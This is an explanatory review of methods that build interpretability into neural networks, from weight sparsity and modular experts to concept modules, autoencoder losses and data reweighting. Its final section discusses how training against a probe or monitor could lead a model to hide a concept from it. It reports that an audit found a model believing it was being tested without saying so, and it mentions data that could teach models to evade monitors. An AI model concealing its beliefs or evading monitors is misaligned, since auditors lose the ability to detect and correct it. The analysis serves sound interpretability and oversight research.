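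*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match what the full models compute. The search selects nodes for a low loss, so it may find a combination that solves the task in a way the full model does not, especially since freezing all the other nodes at their averages puts the model in an unusual state. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their test of faithfulness is imperfect. Drori's objection applies less to their prediction about long lists, because they confirmed it without removing anything from the model.

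### The price of sparse weights and a way around it

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Current hardware is built for dense matrices, and the training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues expect that weight-sparse models will never match the abilities of the best dense ones. They found that making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its performance and its interpretability, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

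They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side, connected by *bridges*, which are small modules placed before each attention layer and each layer of neurons. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back. During training, they ran hybrids made of the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, and trained the sparse model so that the hybrids nearly matched the dense model's predictions.

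The bridges then translate a change in the sparse, readable model into a change in the dense one. The researchers gave the models text that opened with a double quotation mark and altered the sparse model's signal for the type of mark. The translated change made the dense model much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. A second edit, to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These two hand-picked cases in a four-layer model show that the bridges can carry a feature from the sparse model to the dense one, but not that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

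The sparse models were easier to read than dense ones but no better at anything else. Gao has also said that better training is not the main purpose. In the online post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the need to train new models "a downside of our approach", but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. A sparse autoencoder ensures only that few features are active at once, and those features can still be densely connected. Sparse weights prevent this. The method is thus constructive, since it changes the network itself, but its purpose is still largely diagnostic.

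Sparse training may also be less necessary than it seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the computations of ordinary language models can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. They used this to trace circuits directly through neurons, without retraining the model. Sparse training therefore has to improve on a stronger baseline, though a model with 99.9% of its weights removed is still simpler than an ordinary one.

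### Can single weights be understood?

A circuit explains what some weights do on one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for descriptions of single weights that hold on all of a model's usual text. They set one weight to zero, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs, each meant to capture what these places had in common.

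To test a program, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only in the places the program picked out. *Recovery* is the share of the damage that this repairs. They also restored the weight only in all the other places, and called the share repaired in that case the *inverse*. The score is

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it in the places a program picks out leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, above the threshold of 0.75. A program that picks out more than half of all places does not count, because it could repair the damage without being specific. One weight in a model from Gao and colleagues mattered almost only at the words "import" and "from", with a recovery of about 100% and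 an inverse of about 0.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose descriptions succeeded on one new sample of text, and the share whose descriptions succeeded reliably across ten.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

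The two models from Drori make the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same collection of stories. Dense models probably did worse partly because a single weight in them does so little that its effect is hard to describe, since very few of their weights had a large effect. But the sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared only weights with effects of similar size.

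Even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. The shares vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the programs, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Most successful programs were very simple, such as a check for whether a token is a digit. They specify when a weight matters but not what it contributes. The programs cannot express meanings or long-range patterns, so some of the weights without a description may have a clear role that this method cannot capture.

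In one neuron, different input weights matter for numbers with one, two and three digits. This level of detail reveals several smaller parts in what looks, from the activations alone, like a simple detector for numbers.

### Penalties for connections between groups

Making weights sparse doesn't specify which neurons should work together. A modularity penalty addresses this directly by increasing the loss for connections between groups. Filan and colleagues measured clusters in trained networks and, in the same paper, made clusterability a goal of training. In some experiments they added a clusterability term to the loss, and in others they began training from weights that already formed clusters. Both methods made simple networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

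A more clusterable network is useful only if its clusters do different things. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the clusters in ordinary trained models are heavily entangled, then trained models with a loss that discourages interaction between clusters. These models used smaller circuits for their tasks, but their clusters were no more specialized than those of ordinary models. The lack of added specialization agrees with Béna and Goodman's results for two-module networks.

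The smaller circuits still make the model easier to analyse, since there is less of it to examine for each task. But if every cluster handles part of every task, a person cannot study one cluster and ignore the others.

### A cost on distance

*Brain-inspired modular training* starts from a different observation. Someone can swap two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, without changing what the network computes. A neuron's position in a diagram therefore means nothing. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave positions a meaning by placing the neurons in a plane and making long connections expensive, much as long nerve fibres are expensive for a brain. In its simplest form, the added cost is

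cost = λ Σ (A + dᵢⱼ) |wᵢⱼ|

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons *i* and *j*, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and *A* is a charge that applies at any distance. The part with *A* is an ordinary L1 penalty. The part with dᵢⱼ encourages neurons that work together to be close together.

The method also needs to move neurons. Suppose four neurons sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, two in one layer and two in the next. The only connections are the two diagonals, each with a weight of 3. With λ = 1 and *A* = 0, the penalty is 2 × 3 × 1.41 ≈ 8.5. Swapping the two neurons in one layer moves the connections to the sides of the square and lowers the penalty to 6, while the network's output stays the same. Gradient descent can hardly find this improvement by itself, because it would have to build up new connections while dismantling the old ones. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular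 Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) treats swaps as a third part of the method, alongside the L1 penalty and the penalty on distance.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simple tasks, where the result is a diagram in which a person can see separate parts. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, extended it to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act from rewards. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and controlled an agent that moved around a small grid. The researchers changed the cost to

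cost = λ Σ log((dᵢⱼ − dₛ)|wᵢⱼ| + 1)

where dₛ adjusts how much distance matters compared with the size of the weight. The logarithm favours one strong connection over several weak ones. If dᵢⱼ − dₛ is 1, two weights of 1 cost 1.39 together, while a single weight of 2 costs 1.10. A plain L1 penalty would charge the same for both.

As the researchers raised the penalty on distance, the networks split into modules that each controlled movement along one axis. The swaps placed the inputs for an object's horizontal position next to the outputs for moving left and right. Modules this clear required both the penalty and the swaps. The researchers then changed the weights of individual modules in the trained networks and observed the effect on the agent's behaviour, which gives causal evidence that the modules work as they appear to in the diagrams.

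The agents also became somewhat less successful. In the two games with moving obstacles, the modules separated completely only under a high penalty, and the networks then relied more on the position of the goal and less on the positions of the obstacles. This probably explains some of the loss. Whether an obstacle blocks a step to the right depends on both its horizontal and its vertical position, so two modules that each receive only one axis cannot represent this properly. In a third game, where the agent had to go to the correct one of two keys, both modules kept using the input that identified the key, since the task could not be done without it.

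A training penalty can separate functions that are independent, such as moving along different axes. If two functions depend on each other, the penalty may still separate them and leave out the information they share.

### Experts that specialize by document

Language models already use a form of modular architecture called a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a *router* selects a few of them for each token. In ordinary models of this kind, many experts specialize in things like prepositions or punctuation rather than in subjects like mathematics or medicine, so a text on any subject needs nearly all of them.

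Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed only how the model selects experts during training. Tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so all of them have to choose from a shared pool. The router first gives every token *t* a probability pₜ for each expert. The pool then consists of the *d* experts with the highest average:

pool = top d experts by (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

Suppose a document has two tokens, each token uses one of four experts, and the pool has room for two experts. The first token's probabilities for the experts are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second token's are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The averages are 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.25, so the first two experts form the pool. The second token would have chosen the fourth expert but has to use the second instead. If this happens in many documents on the same subject, the experts in the pool learn that subject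 together.

EMO has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token, one of which is always active. About one billion of its 14 billion parameters are active at a time. The researchers randomly varied the size of each document's pool of experts, because a model trained with one size worked badly with any other. They also changed how they applied a standard rule that spreads work evenly over all experts. Applying it to a few documents at a time pushed each document's tokens towards many experts and made training unstable, so they applied it to many documents at once, which only required different documents to use different experts.

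After training on a trillion tokens, EMO was nearly as good as an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same text. It scored slightly higher on one of five sets of tests and lower on the other four, by at most 1.9 percentage points. The large difference appeared when the researchers kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and deleted the rest:

| Experts kept | Loss of accuracy, EMO | Loss of accuracy, ordinary model |
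|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

A few examples from a subject were enough to identify EMO's experts for it. A more elaborate method of choosing experts still did not find useful groups in the ordinary model, so the groups were missing, not just hard to find. Sorting tokens by the experts they used produced groups that corresponded to subjects such as health or US politics in EMO, and to types of word in the ordinary model.

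Besides being readable, EMO lets a user who needs only one subject run the model with much less memory. Early evidence also suggests that parts of it can be improved separately. Wang and colleagues trained a group of 32 experts further and put it back into the full model, which then performed better than before, though not as well as the group did alone.

The experiments show that a group of experts is sufficient for a subject, but not that it is necessary or that deleting it would leave other subjects intact. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the experts for dangerous knowledge, but this would work only if the remaining experts lacked that knowledge. The constraint also does not separate features within an expert, whose neurons may be as polysemantic as any others.

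### Modules that compete for each image

Rossigneux and Haroun produced specialized modules in image classifiers without a separate router. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into modules, usually four. For each image, their method keeps the module with the strongest total activation and sets the activations of the others to zero, so only that module learns from the image.

Left alone, such a competition tends to end with one module winning every time, because winning brings more training. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore added two terms to the loss. Let *q* be the list of probabilities that an image goes to each module, and let *H* be the *entropy*, which is zero when one probability is 1 and highest when all are equal. Then

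routing loss = average of H(q) over the images − H(average of q over the images)

The first term rewards a clear choice for each image, and the second rewards using all the modules equally. Suppose there are two images and two modules. If one image has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is 0.33 − 0.69 = −0.37. If both images have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.33 − 0.33 = 0. It is also 0 if both have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5.

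Although the routing loss doesn't use image labels, the modules specialized by image content. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. Rossigneux and Haroun measured specialization as the *mutual information* between class and module, which is 0 if the two are independent and at most 1.39 with four modules.

| Training on 100 classes from ImageNet | Accuracy | Mutual information |
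|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| Competition between modules | 57.8% | 0.65 |

The clusterability penalty in the table follows Golechha and colleagues' approach, and again it produced almost no specialization. It lowered accuracy about as much as Rossigneux and Haroun's own method did. On CIFAR-100, a second image dataset, both methods scored slightly higher than ordinary training, but the differences were within the normal variation between runs.

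Disabling modules gave a more mixed result. In the layer used for the table, disabling a module lowered accuracy by 11.0 percentage points more on the classes it usually handled than on others. In an ordinary network divided into the same blocks, the difference was 10.6 points. The competition had a clear advantage only in a later layer, where the difference was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. High mutual information shows that the network sends different classes to different modules, but it is weaker evidence that the modules depend less on each other.

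The modules also worked well only under the competition rule used in training. In one network with competition in two layers, accuracy was 59.4% with one active module per layer but fell to 36.2% when all modules were active. The modules had evidently learned to produce conflicting outputs, which interfere with each other unless the rule turns off the modules that lose the competition.

### Language models with a built-in list of concepts

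In EMO and the competing modules, training decides what each part is for. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, decided this in advance. Their model Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has eight billion parameters and learns by filling in hidden tokens. Just before its output layer, a *concept module* rewrites the activations as

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

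Each concept has a fixed direction, and the model sets the concept's strength for each token. Because the output layer is linear, every possible token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. So a person can see how much a concept such as "tourism" contributed to the choice of a word.

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000. The company used language models to tag millions of documents, merged the tags into a list, and trained another model to label the whole training set. People checked the labels for a small sample of the library by looking at words typical of each concept and rating how well different names fitted them. On average, they gave the automatic labels 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50.

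No list can cover everything a language model needs, which is why there are also unknown concepts, about three times as many as known ones. These could easily duplicate the known concepts. The *independence loss* discourages this:

independence loss = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1))

Here Φ contains the known part of the activations for *M* tokens, and Ψ contains the unknown part, each with its average subtracted. *d* is the number of dimensions, and ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΨᵀΦ. The loss is zero when no dimension of one part is correlated with any dimension of the other.

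Two quantities with zero correlation can still be dependent. If a known quantity is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and an unknown one is its square, their correlation is zero, although the first completely determines the second. Madsen and colleagues consider zero correlation sufficient because the output layer is linear. The loss also compares only the known part with the unknown part. It does not separate known concepts from each other, so "football" and "sport" may overlap as much as they would in any other model.

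The concept module accounted for about 88% of the model's predictions by the company's measure. That figure includes unknown concepts, which have no names. For example, if the known concepts contribute 0.3 to a token's score, the unknown ones 1.4 and the remainder 0.3, the measure is 85%, although the known concepts account for only 15%.

Separation was also hard to maintain. The independence loss stayed low for most of the main training run, then rose sharply in the last third. By then, the model depended more on its own estimates of the concepts and less on the correct labels supplied during training. The rise could not have been predicted from the smaller trial runs. A revised loss in a later stage of training reduced the overlap by 19%.

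Building concepts into the model did not automatically give control over its output either. After the main training run, the researchers added the directions of 72 concepts to the activations and had a language model rate the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for concept strength and writing quality. The concepts appeared more strongly than when a prompt asked for them (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions. Although the model used these directions in all its predictions, the researchers concluded that it had never encountered such changes in training, and they added a stage that taught it to respond to them. The ratings rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

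Madsen and colleagues argue that making a model interpretable reduces its performance by only a small amount, which stays the same as models grow. They trained smaller models with and without the concept module, using a wide range of compute. The trend is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the concept library makes up 89% of the smallest models and only 4% of Steerling-8B. On seven tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six older open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the gap may have little to do with the concepts. Comparing Steerling-8B with an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same text without the module would settle whether the concepts contribute to the gap.

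### Scale, cost and who decides

The table lists the largest networks in these experiments and the main cost of each method.

| Method | Network | Main cost | Who or what determines the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute | Training; researchers choose the tasks |
| Cost on distance (Soligo and colleagues) | Two hidden layers of 32 neurons | Somewhat less successful agents | Training |
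| Shared pools of experts (Wang and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters | Up to 1.9 points on general tests | Training, guided by document boundaries |
| Competing modules (Rossigneux and Haroun) | Small image classifiers | About 1 point of accuracy | Training; researchers set the number of modules |
| Concept module (Madsen and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters | Unknown at full size | A library built by language models |

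The methods that work at large scale constrain only a small part of the network. EMO restricts which experts are used but not what happens inside them, and Steerling-8B places its concept module after an ordinary transformer. Training with sparse weights constrains every connection and requires by far the most compute.

All of these methods draw on earlier diagnostic work to some extent. Clusterability penalties use a diagnostic measure as a training objective, and they have produced the least specialization. For the others, diagnostic work mainly identified a problem. Gao and colleagues limited connections in response to research on superposition, and Wang and colleagues chose what to change based on the finding that experts specialize in types of word. Rossigneux and Haroun cite both Béna and Goodman's experiments and the Picbreeder networks as reasons to shape how modules are used instead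 of how they are wired. Brain-inspired modular training draws more on neuroscience than on measurements of trained networks.

EMO has the best evidence of a benefit beyond readability, because its new structure made a task possible that an otherwise identical model could not do. However, EMO did not generalize better as a whole. Steerling-8B became easier to steer only after training for that purpose, and the sparse transformers did not perform better.

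### Sparse is not the same as disentangled

The circuit for quotation marks is nearly disentangled, since one neuron encodes the type of mark and editing a similar signal changed a dense model's answer. But Gao and colleagues found that in more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

Sparse networks can also be fractured. In the bracket circuit, three separate channels detect an open bracket. The researchers merged some apparently redundant nodes by hand to simplify the diagram, while noting that this could hide superposition. They thought the redundancy was probably harmless, and it may be harmless for explaining the task. But someone who edits only one of the three channels changes only part of the concept.

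The kind of separation a method aims for also matters. *Clustering units in neural networks* suggests that having modules reflect separate factors in the input may be a different goal from having them contribute separately to the output. EMO's experts are grouped by the subject of the input. This is enough to run the experts for one subject alone, but arithmetic in medical and financial texts could still end up in different experts. The pool rule may even encourage this duplication, because the two texts can draw on different pools. Correcting an arithmetic error in the experts for one subject and then testing the other would show whether the model learned the skill once or twice.

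## Using a structural measure as a training signal

Researchers set the formula for a distance penalty or a limit on connections before training. Two methods from 2026 instead take their signal from the structure a network has already developed. In one, a second network learns regularities in the first network's activations, and the loss penalises deviations from them. In the other, researchers measure how a trained network's structure depends on its data, then work out which data would produce a different structure.

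### An autoencoder inside the loss

Sheppard and colleagues call their second network a *unified factored organizer*, or UFO, after the unified factored representations of the Picbreeder networks. It is an autoencoder that trains alongside the main network. Its bottleneck has only two or four numbers, whereas a sparse autoencoder has a large dictionary.

The reasoning is that memorised answers are hard to compress. A small autoencoder can learn to rebuild a network's activations if the network applies the same rule to every example, but not if it stores each training example separately, because its activations on one example then can't be predicted from its activations on another.

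One version reads a single neuron at a time. For a network that draws a picture, let *r* be the list of a neuron's activations at every pixel, and let r̂ be the autoencoder's reconstruction of this list. With *K* neurons and *n* pixels,

reconstruction error = Σₖ ‖r̂ₖ − rₖ‖² / Kn

total loss = task loss + λ(t) × reconstruction error

The factor λ(t) starts at zero, which gives the network time to begin learning the picture, and then rises to a fixed level. In each training step, gradient descent first updates the main network to lower the total loss while the autoencoder stays fixed, then updates the autoencoder while the main network stays fixed.

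The researchers first rescale each neuron's activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise, dividing all activations by ten would cut the squared error by a factor of 100 without making anything more regular.

The autoencoder could also learn to reconstruct irregular activations. Suppose its squared errors for one neuron at four pixels are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 4. The last pixel accounts for nearly 99% of the total error, so an autoencoder trained on all four would mostly learn to reconstruct that one. To prevent this, the UFO learns only from the pixels it already reconstructs best, such as the best quarter for each neuron. The main network's loss still includes all four pixels, so training pushes the main network to change its activation at the fourth.

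A second version uses the activations of all the neurons in a layer on a single input. Both versions can also use attention weights, which determine how much information one position in a text receives from another.

### More regular butterflies, with copies

In the first experiment, Sheppard and colleagues trained networks for 50,000 steps to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder. Training with either version of the UFO produced more neurons with symmetric maps than ordinary training did. Kumar and colleagues had suspected that good structure might require a different path of learning, such as open-ended breeding. This result suggests that gradient descent with an extra term in the loss can produce some of that structure. However, both networks trained with the UFO drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the network with ordinary training.

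The published maps come from successful runs. Quality varied with the random starting weights, and badly tuned settings produced networks that could not draw the butterfly properly. Ordinary training also produced a few symmetric neurons. The comparison is based on how the maps look, and weight sweeps like those of Kumar and colleagues would be a better test.

The single-neuron version also produced many near-identical neurons, possibly as a side effect of the measure. An autoencoder can rebuild ten copies of a regular map as easily as one. If half the neurons have an error of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average is 0.5, and replacing the irregular half with copies of the regular half lowers it to 0.1. But a concept split into redundant pieces is fractured by definition. The maps look the same whether the copies all depend on one earlier neuron or the network computes each separately.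 In the first case, changing the earlier neuron still alters all the copies together. In the second, editing one copy leaves the others unchanged.

### Faster grokking

The second experiment used division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. There are 9,312 such problems. Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of them and recorded when it first solved at least 99% of the other half. They used eight random starts for each condition.

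With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps. The first three columns of figures in the table show the median with both weight decay and a UFO. The UFO learned from the examples it rebuilt best in the first column, from all examples in the second, and not at all in the third. The last column shows a UFO that learned from the examples it rebuilt best, without weight decay. "Attention link" means the attention from one fixed position to another in one attention head.

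| What the UFO reads | Best-rebuilt examples | All examples | Never learns | Best-rebuilt, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention link, across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 runs succeeded | 11,000 (6 of 8 runs succeeded) |
| A layer's attention, on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 | 16,000 |
| One neuron, across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs succeeded) | 79,000 | 92,000 | 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
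| A layer's neurons, on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 | 66,000 |

The fastest version needed about one-twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the median run with no UFO took 1,255,000 steps. The same version was 114 times as fast as that, but two of its eight runs never generalized. The version that read a whole layer's attention was 78 times as fast, and all eight of its runs generalized.

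This is better evidence than the butterflies, because accuracy on new problems is not part of the loss. In both whole-layer versions in the table, even an autoencoder with fixed random weights made learning 2.4 to 3 times as fast, so pushing the activations towards a few dimensions accounts for some of the benefit. Learning from the best-rebuilt examples sped up learning by a further factor of 2.5 for attention but only 1.3 for neurons.

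In these two versions, an autoencoder that learned from all examples did worse than one that never learned. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the learning autoencoder adapts to the irregular activations, so the main network is under less pressure to correct them.

Other methods can also speed up grokking greatly. Sheppard and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who amplified the slowly changing part of the gradient. Combined with weight decay, this made learning about 50 times as fast as with neither. The best UFO made learning 157 times as fast, but the tasks and settings differ too much to rank the two methods. Lee and colleagues did not use a measure of regularity, so a large speed-up alone is not evidence that regular representations caused it. The UFO's advantage over its own fixed version is more relevant evidence.

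### Steps, compute and language models

A step with a UFO requires more computation than an ordinary step. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge this but do not give the total compute, which can be roughly estimated from the network sizes. The transformer has about 400,000 weights and processes six tokens for each of the 512 problems in a batch, which takes about 1.2 billion multiplications. The single-link autoencoder has about 2.4 million weights but processes only 40 attention links, which takes about 95 million. With gradient calculations included, a step with a UFO needs about a tenth more compute, so a twelvefold reduction in steps is roughly an elevenfold reduction in compute.

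The single-neuron version processes 1,024 neurons with an equally large autoencoder, which takes about 2.4 billion multiplications. Each step then needs three to four times as much compute as an ordinary step. This version only halves the number of steps, so it would use more compute overall than weight decay alone.

Neither estimate includes the search for good settings. Sheppard and colleagues found theirs by trial and error, and chose the weight decay so that the baseline would generalize reliably after about 100,000 steps rather than as quickly as possible. In Pracher and colleagues' networks, doubling weight decay roughly halved the delay, up to the point where the networks stopped generalizing. A baseline tuned for speed could therefore close part of the gap without extra computation per step.

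The experiments do not include a language model trained on ordinary text. The single-neuron version cannot currently handle one, because it needs a separate slot for every possible input. The whole-layer version does not need these slots, but in the arithmetic task it relied on fixed-length sequences in which each position always had the same role. The narrow bottleneck may be another obstacle. The answer to a division problem is one of 97 numbers, which two coordinates can represent as points on a circle. A sentence involves many independent features, and forcing them through two coordinates would destroy most of them.

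Sheppard and colleagues hope that training a network to be easier for another network to model could also make it more capable. Cammarata describes an association between learning and readability that arose without such training. Architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn unintentionally made the last layer of InceptionV1 readable. If ordinary improvements generally make networks more readable, a structural term in the loss has to improve on networks that already include them.

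### Working backwards from structure to data

Wang and Murfet's *patterning* changes the training data, or how much each part of it counts, but not the network's architecture. They call it the dual of interpretability, which looks for the structure in a trained network, because patterning starts with a desired structure and looks for data that would produce it.

The method depends on *susceptibilities*, a term from physics, where it describes for example how strongly a material becomes magnetised in a magnetic field. Let μ be a list of structural measurements, such as the amount of slack in each attention head, and let *h* be a list of how much each kind of data counts in training. For small changes,

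dμ = χ dh

where χ is a table of susceptibilities. The entry in row *i* and column *k* gives the change in measurement *i* when data of kind *k* counts slightly more. To find the data change for a wanted structural change, the researchers invert the relation:

dh = χ† dμ(target)

The symbol χ† stands for the pseudoinverse of χ. If several data changes would have the wanted effect, it gives the smallest.

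Suppose one more unit of weight on repeated phrases raises measurement A by 2 and measurement B by 1, while one more unit on lists of numbers raises both by 1. To raise A by 1 without changing B, a researcher would add one unit to repeated phrases and remove one from lists of numbers. A then changes by 2 − 1 = 1 and B by 1 − 1 = 0. Adding weight to repeated phrases alone would also raise B.

Estimating χ does not require training a new network for every kind of data. Wang and Murfet let the weights wander around their trained values, as Hoogland and colleagues did to estimate the local learning coefficient, λ. At each stop they record φ, the rise in the overall loss when only one attention head has changed. They also record ℓ − L, the difference between the loss on a particular token and the average loss. The susceptibility is

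χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. When it is positive, giving the token more weight raises the loss at the head settings where both quantities are high. This restricts the head to a narrower range of settings, so φ falls on average and the susceptibility is negative.

### What the equation contributed to the experiments

In the induction circuit experiment, each token had 16 susceptibilities, one for each attention head. A single pattern shared by most of the data accounted for about 96% of their variation. A second pattern accounted for only about 2%, but it linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction heads. Wang and Murfet targeted this second pattern, which simplifies the equation because the best data change is then to reweight each token according to its score on the pattern. Tokens scoring −2 or lower received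 the full new weight, those scoring 0 or higher kept a weight of 1, and the weight changed linearly in between. With a full weight of 4, for example, a token scoring −1 received a weight of 2.5.

As described earlier, induction heads almost disappeared when the selected tokens did not count and formed sooner when they counted four times. Wang and Murfet showed this by separately measuring how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The susceptibilities alone would have been a worse guide. The second pattern's share of the variation fell from 3.0% to 1.0% when the circuit was suppressed, but it also fell to 2.9% at double weight and 2.2% at quadruple weight, even though the models at quadruple weight often had more induction heads. These shares come from one model per setting.

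Reweighting produced the intended structure but did not make the models better overall. Models trained without it had lower loss on the original text than all the others, including those with more induction heads. Suppressing the circuit also somewhat changed how the heads responded to numbers, word endings and opening brackets.

In the bracket experiment, the aim was to favour one of two rules, correct nesting or equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under simplifying assumptions, the equation gives

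change in weight ∝ χ(counting) − χ(nesting)

for each string, if the aim is to favour nesting. Wang and Murfet calculated the susceptibilities of 1,024 strings, using three models that had learned each rule. They then looked at the most extreme strings, described what these had in common, and generated thousands more. One type was a correctly nested string with two extra closing brackets at the end. For the other type, the most extreme strings had no visible feature in common, so the researchers imitated slightly less extreme ones. The equation thus narrowed the search, and human judgement did the rest.

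The changes were also large. One dataset had 36,600 of its 200,000 strings replaced, and the other had 67,100 removed and about 76,000 added. Wang and Murfet suggest that the size of the changes may explain why λ moved as predicted with the first dataset but not with the second, since the equation strictly holds only for tiny changes.

The compute required is a serious obstacle. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training the three-million-parameter model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because training compute grows with the square of model size while the compute needed to measure one checkpoint grows only in proportion to it. But this assumes a fixed sample of text and a fixed number of parts to measure. The induction experiment scored a large amount of training text, and larger models need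 more text. The researchers propose training another model to predict the susceptibilities instead of measuring them directly.

Patterning also needs an example of the structure it is meant to produce. Wang and Murfet had a model with an induction circuit and models that had already learned each bracket rule. Nobody has a language model with a known unified representation of arithmetic from which to measure the corresponding susceptibilities.

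In a preliminary experiment, the researchers replaced half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of up to 50 brackets, and the model came to organise these brackets by run length. The original model had organised only spaces this way. But the researchers chose this change by analogy with spaces, without using the equation.

### When the measure becomes the target

Training on a structural measure can improve the measure without improving the structure. Suppose a model represents a concept in the activation of one neuron, h₁, and a probe reads the concept from there. A developer who wants the model to stop using the concept adds λh₁² to the loss. The model could stop representing the concept, or it could move the concept to a second neuron, h₂, and change the next layer to read it from there. Both solutions bring the penalty to zero, but if the concept is useful for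 the task, only the second keeps the task loss low. Training will then tend to move the concept to h₂, where the probe doesn't detect it.

Changing a feature's direction is evidently not hard for a network. Stecher and colleagues found long-lasting features whose directions changed almost completely during ordinary training, with no probe to avoid, while the features kept responding to largely the same inputs.

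The clusterability penalties in the previous section made networks more clusterable, but the clusters became no more specialized. This is direct evidence that training can satisfy a measure without producing the structure researchers want. However, clusterability was a poor guide to function even before anyone trained on it. A measure that worked well until it was added to the loss would be more worrying.

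Work with sparse features has had a more encouraging result, though it did not try to remove a concept. Sheppard and colleagues cite Lai and Heimersheim (2025), who trained a small transformer together with sparse autoencoders so that its activations would be easier to split into sparse features. The transformer's own loss even improved slightly. But the training directly rewarded lower reconstruction error, so a new autoencoder with a different design and seed, trained only after the transformer was finished, would give better evidence that the features had become cleaner in general.

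How much a developer loses when a measure stops working depends on what the measure is for. If a UFO's reconstruction error becomes uninformative, researchers can still check whether the network solves new problems. A tool for detecting hidden misbehaviour is harder to replace. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such a tool. One language model turns another model's activations into a written description, and a third tries to rebuild the activations from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

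If a developer then penalised Claude whenever a description mentioned a test, Claude might stop forming the belief, or it might encode the belief in a way the tool no longer described. In either case, the next auditor would find no mention of a test.

### Keeping the measure out of the loss

One reply is to use the measure to choose training data, as patterning does, instead of adding it to the loss. In Wang and Murfet's experiments, the token weights were fixed before the new models began training. The gradients carried no signal about the susceptibilities, so training did not directly reward changing them without changing the structure.

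The protection is only partial, because a developer who tries 100 datasets and keeps the one with the best reading also selects for models that merely look good on the measure, though less efficiently than gradient descent would. Wang and Murfet plan a version that adjusts the data repeatedly during training, which would bring the measurement closer to a feedback loop. The content of the data also matters. According to the newsletter *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, training data that describes monitors can cause models to evade them.

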